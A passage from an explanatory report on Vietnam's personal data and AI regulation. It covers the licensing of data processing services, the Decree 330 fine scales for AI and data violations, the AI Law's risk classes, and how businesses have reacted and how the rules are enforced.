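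This matters most when a customer asks for deletion. The shop must normally delete her chats from its logs and training files, so it cannot use them in the next round of training. Withdrawing consent would not oblige the shop to undo earlier training, but a deletion request covers data the shop still holds. If the model has memorised her details, she could argue that the shop must remove them from the model too, which might mean retraining it within the ordinary deadline of 20 days.

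The shop's best reply is to cite Article 14, which allows a controller that cannot delete data "for justifiable reasons" to notify the person instead. The law doesn't specify whether the cost of retraining counts. A filter that blocks the phone number in the model's answers would protect the customer in practice but would not delete the data.

Decree 330 leaves the same gap. For the more serious AI violations, officials can order an organisation to destroy unlawfully processed personal data, but the decree does not mention destroying a model trained on that data. It does expressly provide for destroying credit scores that a lender created unlawfully. Officials may also confiscate the "means" of an AI violation, which could conceivably include a model, though that reading is a stretch.

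### The licence for data processing services

Some AI companies need a certificate from the Ministry of Public Security before they can operate. Article 21 of Decree 356 lists nine kinds of "personal data processing services" that require one. They include running automated software on a controller's behalf, collecting data from websites and social networks, mining data to predict users' behaviour, and automated processing based on AI. Educational apps that recognise pupils' emotions are also on the list.

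A firm that runs chatbots for other businesses clearly needs the certificate. The furniture shop, which trains a model for its own use, probably doesn't, because it isn't selling data processing. It is less clear whether a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public needs one, because the entry on AI, unlike the one on automated software, does not require the work to be done on someone else's behalf.

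To qualify, an organisation must meet several conditions in Article 22:

- it is established under Vietnamese law;
- the person in charge of its data processing is a Vietnamese citizen who lives permanently in Vietnam;
- it has at least three qualified data protection staff, as well as suitable managers and equipment;
- the ministry has found its impact assessments satisfactory.

Each of the three staff needs a college degree, training in data protection, and at least two years' experience in a field such as law, IT or compliance. But Decree 330 sets a fine for processing firms whose data protection staff have less than three years' experience. The two decrees seem to conflict, so a careful firm will hire people with at least three years' experience.

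The first condition excludes a foreign AI company that has no Vietnamese subsidiary. Decree 356 doesn't specify whether such a company may serve Vietnamese clients from abroad without a certificate. The entry on automated software is broad enough to cover some foreign cloud services, but the decree's article on cloud computing doesn't mention a licence.

The ministry has 10 days to check an application and 30 days to decide once the file is complete. Decree 356 gave existing firms no grace period. A firm that operates without a certificate faces a fine of VND 50–80 million and may also have to hand over its proceeds, which could cost it far more than the fine.

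### Fines for AI systems

Decree 330 took effect on 19 August 2026, the day the government issued it. Article 67 sets the fines for AI. The amounts below are for organisations, and individuals pay half.

| Failure or violation | Fine (VND million) | Can officials suspend the system? |
|---|---|---|
| No yearly compliance check | 20–50 | No |
| No notice or explanation of the algorithm | 50–70 | No |
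| No way to opt out of automated processing | 50–70 | No |
| No sorting of systems by risk level | 50–70 | No |
| No human oversight, or no human review on request, for decisions that affect people's rights | 70–100 | Yes, for 3–6 months |
| Using AI to harm security or another person's honour, dignity or property | 70–100 | Yes, for 3–6 months |

The top fine is only about US$4,000. For a company that depends on its AI system, a suspension of several months would be a much heavier penalty.

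Under Decree 330, a company can be fined for denying someone the right to have a human reconsider an automated decision, but neither Article 30 of the 2025 Law nor Article 10 of Decree 356 grants that right. The right also covers fewer decisions than the duty to give notice, since it applies only to those that affect security, public order or someone's lawful rights and interests.

Article 66 sets separate fines for big data systems, at VND 50–100 million for missing oversight or review and VND 30–50 million for missing notice or explanation. A law firm's alert, Global Vietnam Lawyers' *Decree No. 330/2026/ND-CP* (2026), combines the AI and big data scales, giving the big data range for oversight and the AI range for notice. The decree doesn't settle which scale applies to a system that is both an AI system and a big data system.

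### What the AI Law adds

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or AI Law, on 10 December 2025, while Chinh was still prime minister, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government issued the main implementing decree on 30 April, after he had left office, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead ministry for this law, so a company that trains AI on personal data may have to deal with two ministries.

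Article 7 bans using data to train, test or run AI in breach of the personal data rules, so training on data collected without a legal basis breaks both laws.

The AI Law also sorts systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems could cause significant harm to people or the country. Medium-risk systems could mislead or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI, and everything else is low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the ministry of medium-risk and high-risk ones before putting them into use. The furniture shop's chatbot would probably be medium-risk. Whatever its risk level, the shop must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

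It is unclear whether this classification also satisfies Article 30 of the 2025 Law. The middle level depends on whether users could be deceived, which has little to do with how much personal data a system uses. A program that quietly predicts customers' illnesses from their purchases might threaten their privacy without deceiving anyone.

High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before anyone uses them. Providers must manage the quality of the training data, keep logs and design the system so that humans can intervene. They must also give users and affected people a general description of how the system works, but need not reveal source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. Decree 356 also imposes a duty to explain but sets no such limit, though a similar level of detail would probably be enough.

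The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) took effect on 15 August. It has 46 entries in six sectors, and Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* also reports that total. Transport accounts for 31 entries, including 25 for aviation. An outside body must certify the systems in six entries, while providers of the other systems may assess their own.

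Several entries cover systems that use personal data directly, such as those that track pupils' faces and emotions, or that infer people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can act on it. Customer service chatbots are not on the list. Most entries apply only when the system acts without human approval. Automated lending, for example, counts only if the system makes the final decision, no credit officer approves it separately, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A bank can keep its system off the list by having an officer approve each loan, but it still needs the customer's consent to score their credit.

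Providers and deployers of listed systems in use before 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

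## How did businesses and outside analysts receive the rules, and are they enforced?

Business groups objected mainly to the reliance on consent, the paperwork and the controls on sending data abroad. The government has cut some of the paperwork, but it has not added a general legitimate interests ground for processing data or set up an independent regulator. So far, the Ministry of Public Security seems to enforce the rules mostly by reviewing companies' files and sending many back. Detailed fines have existed only since August 2026, and a search of news coverage found no report of officials imposing one.

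### Reliance on consent

This objection predates Decree 13. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, told the ministry that its draft decree departed from "global norms" on consent and cross-border transfers, according to IAPP's *CIPL submits comments on Vietnam's Draft Decree on Personal Data Protection*. BSA is a trade association for business software companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI. In May 2025, while the National Assembly was considering the bill, it asked for other legal grounds, such as legitimate interests, and for two years to prepare after the law passed (BSA, 2025).

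It got neither, and the law took effect about six months after the vote. Shivhare and colleagues think the lack of a legitimate interests ground could cause difficulties for businesses wanting to expand across borders. They also note that Article 19 allows use without consent in "other cases prescribed by law", which leaves room for more grounds later.

BSA's members would gain from a looser rule, but the objection has some merit. If a company must ask permission for every harmless use of data, customers see more requests and probably read fewer of them. But a legitimate interests rule lets a company judge for itself, at least at first, whether its needs outweigh its customers' interests. Such a rule works best when the regulator has enough staff to check those judgments.

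Businesses did better on deadlines. In October 2025, BSA (2025) asked for reasonable time limits for answering people's requests, and Decree 356 relaxed most of the old limits. It is hard to tell how much BSA influenced the change.

### The cost and uncertainty of filing

Decree 13 in principle required every business with employees in Vietnam to file a processing impact assessment, however low the risk. Murata (村田, 2024) reported in *公安省の個人データ影響評価書受付実務の現状*, a newsletter from the Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi, that companies found the official forms confusing and had to prepare many attachments, all in Vietnamese. The ministry's cybersecurity department, A05, had few staff to check files from what was, in theory, every business in the country, and it kept asking companies for more detail.

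The later rules addressed part of this complaint with exemptions for some transfers and a single filing. Shivhare and colleagues write that the single filing resolved uncertainty under Decree 13 about whether every transfer needed its own file. They call the new exemptions "a notable easing".

Companies still have to work out whether an exemption covers them. The 2025 Law exempts organisations that store employees' data in the cloud, for example. In Vietnam Law Magazine's *Businesses face tightened personal data protection requirements*, Luu Xuan Vinh of the law firm Asia Legal says this covers storage used only for internal management, and that a company must file if it lets a foreign entity access and process the data. Captain Pham Ngoc Hoa of A05 similarly advises companies to look at the purpose of the storage or transfer. A Vietnamese subsidiary whose foreign parent manages its staff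 records may therefore need to rely on the separate exemption for managing staff across borders.

According to Index.vn's *Less than 20percent of cross border personal data impact assessments meet standards* (2026), an expert from A05 said that foreign-invested companies generally file their cross-border data impact assessments, but that fewer than 20% of files meet the required standard. The expert mainly attributed this to some companies treating the assessment as a formality instead of a way to manage risk.

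The same expert acknowledged that many companies cannot tell from the department's written comments what to change. A05 wants to analyse the common errors and give clearer guidance so that companies can fix their files in one attempt. Because roughly four in five files fall short, unclear guidance seems at least as likely a cause as carelessness.

Shivhare and colleagues advise organisations to act with "caution and curiosity", being cautious in case the authorities unexpectedly flag something and curious about what has worked for others. They suggest the need for caution is perhaps a feature of the regime rather than a fault. If so, it probably favours large companies, which can hire lawyers who have already seen many files succeed or fail.

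### Controls on sending data abroad

In its May 2025 comments, BSA also asked Vietnam to accept other safeguards for transfers: contracts, international certifications, and binding corporate rules, which a multinational adopts to govern data moving between its companies. The 2025 Law added none of them. Shivhare and colleagues judge that the present regime "doubles down on the state-supervised model", although they also see an effort to keep compliance from becoming too onerous.

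Businesses have also complained about overlapping laws. In a November 2024 letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (2024), an American business group, industry representatives urged the ministry to delay the Data Law and leave personal data to dedicated rules. The Assembly passed the law that month with personal data included, though Decree 356 later removed most of the duplicate assessments.

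By August 2026 the software industry was defending part of the system it had wanted to loosen. Commenting on the draft Data Security Law, BSA (2026) asked the ministry to keep the single assessment in Decree 356 rather than require annual reports on transfers, as the draft proposed. BSA argued that the reports, planned approvals and export bans contradicted Vietnam's trade agreements, including the one with the European Union, and asked for at least 60 days of consultation.

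The government changed some of the draft before it reached the Assembly. The August version sorted data into four levels. In October, *Dự thảo Luật An ninh dữ liệu* (2026), published in the government newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, described a bill that had five levels of risk and aimed to limit new administrative procedures. The bill still required prior approval for higher-risk data, so BSA had not obtained the main change it wanted.

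The United States government has raised a similar concern about the AI Law. The International Trade Administration's *Vietnam Country Commercial Guide* calls on Vietnam to clarify how the law classifies risk and to avoid overly burdensome measures for high-risk systems.

### The police ministry as regulator

Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security enforces the rules alongside its police and security work, whereas each European Union country has a data protection authority that is meant to act independently of the government. Shivhare and colleagues write that the differences in governance "could not be much starker", and that enforcement in Vietnam remains closely tied to national security, public order and cybersecurity. They also see a tension between the 2025 Law, which gives individuals rights, and the Data Law, which treats data more as a national asset.

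The government sees the link with security as a reason for the law. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam urged to fast track personal data protection law*, the drafting committee's main goal was a single framework that would strengthen data protection, promote the digital economy, and "safeguard national security and data sovereignty". The committee also connected the law to human rights and "people-centered development".

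Hanoi Times' *Vietnam suggests US$3,475 penalty for personal data breach* reports an official's argument for an earlier draft decree. The official said that the theft and sale of personal data had become increasingly common and that more companies were using people's data without telling them, which put national security and social order at risk.

There is a reasonable case for involving the police, because stolen data help criminals commit fraud, and investigating the trade in them takes powers and technical skills that a small privacy office might lack. The case for making the police the main regulator is weaker. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is a large user of personal data and benefits from the law's wide exceptions for state agencies. Anyone who thinks the police have misused their data would have to complain to that ministry.

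Decree 330 extends the power to fine to more officials and agencies, all of them part of the state. Articles 73 to 77 give this power to the heads of provincial and commune governments, central bank inspectors, the border guard, the coast guard, and several agencies that supervise telecoms, media and e-commerce. Article 2 lists the organisations that can be fined, including companies, social organisations and foreign non-governmental organisations. It does not name state agencies, although general entries such as "information system managers" might include some.

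The draft Data Security Law raised the same worry because it would have required some companies to connect their systems to a monitoring centre run by the ministry. BSA asked that the ministry receive only summary alerts or system logs, with explicit safeguards against government access to personal data and trade secrets.

Some outside analysts have been neutral or favorable. Baker McKenzie's *Decoding Vietnam's PDP Law* describes the law as similar in structure to the GDPR, with added Vietnamese priorities such as national security. Shivhare and colleagues note that the Future of Privacy Forum called Vietnam's framework "highly fragmented" in 2022, and write that the present picture "could not be more different". They credit the new law with giving the digital economy more clarity.

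### The missing fines

Decree 13 had no scale of fines. It provided only that violators could face disciplinary action, administrative penalties or prosecution, depending on the case.

Article 8 of the 2025 Law filled part of the gap by setting three maximum fines for organisations:

- for buying or selling personal data, 10 times the proceeds;
- for breaking the rules on cross-border transfers, 5% of the previous year's revenue;
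- for other violations, VND 3 billion, or about US$113,000.

If either of the first two calculations gives less than VND 3 billion, the maximum is VND 3 billion. The maximums for individuals are half those for organisations. These were only maximums, and officials had no detailed scale of fines under the new law until Decree 330.

| Violation | Fine for an organisation | What else officials can order |
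|---|---|---|
| No processing assessment | VND 20–30 million | Stop processing until the ministry confirms the file |
| No transfer assessment | VND 30–50 million | Stop transfers until the ministry confirms the file |
| No contract with the foreign recipient | VND 50–100 million | Stop transfers until the ministry confirms the file |
| Reporting a harmful violation more than 72 hours after discovery | VND 40–60 million | Complete the notification |
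| Tracing de-identified data back to people | VND 50–60 million | Destroy the results |
| Not deleting children's data when required | VND 100–200 million | Suspend the related processing for 3–6 months |
| Selling personal data unlawfully | 2–10 times the proceeds | Destroy the data and hand over the proceeds |
| Unassessed transfer that leaks the data of 10,000 citizens or more | 1–5% of Vietnamese revenue | Suspend transfers for 6–12 months |

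*New Data Sanctions Regime Has Real Teeth*, an alert from the law firm DFDL, mainly argues that companies' exposure has risen sharply. That is true of the percentage fines and the fines for selling data, but most of the other fines are small for a company of any size. The maximum fine for tracing de-identified data back to people is about US$2,300, a weak deterrent given how much the rules depend on de-identification.

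An order to stop could do far more harm than the fine. A retailer that has never prepared a processing assessment might have to stop using customers' data until the ministry confirms its file. If the ministry confirms only satisfactory files, the low pass rate suggests a long wait. These orders also restore some of the power over transfers that the ministry lost in the 2025 Law, because it can again stop transfers over a missing file, even when nobody alleges a threat to national security.

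Article 60 of the Government of Vietnam's Decree 330 sets fines for breaching duties on children's data that the 2025 Law largely dropped. An organisation can be fined for not checking a child's age, or for using the data of a child aged seven or over without consent from both the child and a legal representative. The drafters seem to have kept these duties from Decree 13. A company could argue that it cannot be fined for failing to do something the law no longer requires, but checking ages is safer.

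### How the percentage fines work

Suppose a firm had revenue of VND 500 billion in Vietnam last year. It sends customer data abroad without preparing a transfer assessment, and the data of 250,000 Vietnamese citizens leaks. The fine for a leak affecting 100,000 to just under 1 million people is 2–3% of revenue, so the firm faces VND 10–15 billion, or roughly US$380,000–570,000. Without the leak, the fine for the missing assessment would have been VND 30–50 million.

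The other bands are 1–2% for leaks affecting at least 10,000 people and 3–5% for those affecting 1 million or more. Leaks affecting fewer than 10,000 people carry no percentage fine. The top band also applies to a company that keeps sending data abroad after an order to stop, if this harms national defence or security.

Article 8 of the 2025 Law doesn't specify whether "revenue" means Vietnamese or worldwide revenue. Article 7 of Decree 330 repeats that wording for the maximum fine, but Article 56, which sets the actual scale, uses revenue "generated in the Vietnamese market". DFDL reads it the same way. A multinational therefore doesn't risk a fine based on its global sales under the current decree. The government could perhaps change this by amending the decree, since the law doesn't limit the calculation to Vietnam.

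Vietnam's fines are difficult to compare with Europe's. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Vietnam's 5% is a higher rate, but for most multinationals it applies to a much smaller sum.

If the percentage gives less than VND 3 billion, officials use a fixed scale instead, which considerably lowers fines for smaller firms. A firm with VND 90 billion in revenue and the same leak would owe VND 1.8–2.7 billion at 2–3%, but it owes only VND 500 million to 1 billion on the fixed scale. The fixed scale also applies to a foreign service with millions of Vietnamese users but no Vietnamese revenue, so its fine for even the largest leak could not exceed VND 3 billion.

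A leak abroad does not by itself trigger a percentage fine. DFDL links these fines to leaks that result from missing consent, contracts or safeguards. Article 56 looks narrower, covering companies that did not prepare an assessment, concealed or misdeclared their data flows, or ignored an order to stop. A company that filed honestly and then lost data to hackers would probably face the ordinary fines for any failings in its security or response. This gives companies a strong reason to file, even if the ministry then finds fault with the filing.

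For unlawful sales, officials count the whole value of the transactions without deducting the seller's costs. A company that earned VND 400 million from selling a customer list would face a fine of VND 800 million to VND 4 billion and would also have to hand over the VND 400 million. If the case shows signs of a crime, officials must refer it for possible prosecution.

### The enforcement record

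The best evidence of enforcement is A05's review of files. Murata described the department's repeated requests for more detail in 2024, and the pass rate of under 20% shows that it was still examining files critically in 2026. The pass rate does not show how many companies had filed, or how many the department had inspected or punished for not filing.

News coverage of Decree 330 has explained the fines but has not reported any actual cases. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính* (2026), published three days after the decree took effect, sets out who is liable and which rules apply. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the decree is not being enforced, because it is less than four months old and officials may not publicise small fines.

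Decree 330's own rules will also slow the first cases. Officials must generally judge violations committed before 19 August 2026 under the older decrees on fines, unless the new decree is more lenient. They have only one year to impose a fine, counted from the end of the violation if it has already stopped. That gives a department with few staff little time to discover a leak that a company has kept quiet.
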